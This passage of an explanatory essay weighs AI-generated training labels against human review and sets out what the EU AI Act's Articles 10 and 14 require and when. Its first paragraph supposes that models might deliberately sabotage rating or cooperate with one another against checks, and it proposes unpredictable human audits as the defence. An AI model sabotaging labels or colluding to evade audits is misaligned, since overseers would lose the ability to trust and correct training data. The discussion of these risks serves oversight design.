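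The third reply is that future models might deliberately sabotage the rating process, and people have much more experience guarding against dishonest people than against dishonest models. A second model would be a particularly poor safeguard, since it might fail in the same way or cooperate with the first. A random audit by people would help, provided the model couldn't tell which items they would check. The audit could work even if people weren't better than the model on average, as long as they noticed enough of the bad labels for sabotage to show up in the sample.

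Jain and colleagues accept that people's role may change. Even if AI raters supply all the training labels, people may still provide data to train those raters, judge how well they work and write the rules they follow. The case for automation also relies on people to write and approve the principles. It is a good argument against having a person approve every label, but not against having people approve the rules and the decision to use the dataset.

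Written principles also leave gaps. A rule that an assistant should be "respectful" doesn't settle whether the assistant should correct a grieving user's mistake, so the model applying the rule has to choose. If nobody reviews these choices, the model gradually sets the policy. Whoever approved the principles should therefore see a sample of the labels, including some that models or people disagreed on, and be able to change the rule. Accountability also depends on this review. A company may be liable for its product regardless, but it can't explain or correct a labelling decision without a record of who chose the rule and what the audits found.

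The hardest problem for human audits is getting gold labels. Jain and colleagues expect these labels to become harder to collect as models improve, and suggest there may already be no good way to get them for some questions, such as moral ones. When a model is better than the available experts on factual questions, blind rechecks, planted errors and later outcomes can help. People can still decide what the rule should be on moral questions, but it would be misleading to call their decision a measurement of the model's accuracy.

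### What the EU AI Act requires

Jain and colleagues also argue that effective human oversight under the EU's AI Act requires people and AI to do better together than either does alone, and that otherwise there is little reason to keep people involved in most decisions. The Act itself doesn't set that test. Its separate rules for data and for oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are AI for certain sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

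The current text of Article 10, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires developers to manage their training, validation and testing data properly, including annotation, labelling and cleaning. Developers must state what the data are supposed to measure, look for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". (The Commission's summary on the same page omits the qualifier about extent, but the summary isn't binding.) The article doesn't require a person to make or approve each label. A developer could use a model for most of the labelling, though it would be hard to show that errors are as rare as possible without something like a random audit.

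Article 14 covers human oversight of a system in use, so it doesn't regulate labelling. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for over-reliance. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. They therefore need authority as well as skill at spotting errors. The law allows exceptions to the two-person rule in areas such as policing and border control.

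Neither article applies yet, because the July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late, which made the rules more burdensome than expected.

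General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under a different chapter of the Act, whose duties have applied since August 2025. Article 10 therefore doesn't cover the preference data used to train such a model unless it is also part of the data for a high-risk system.
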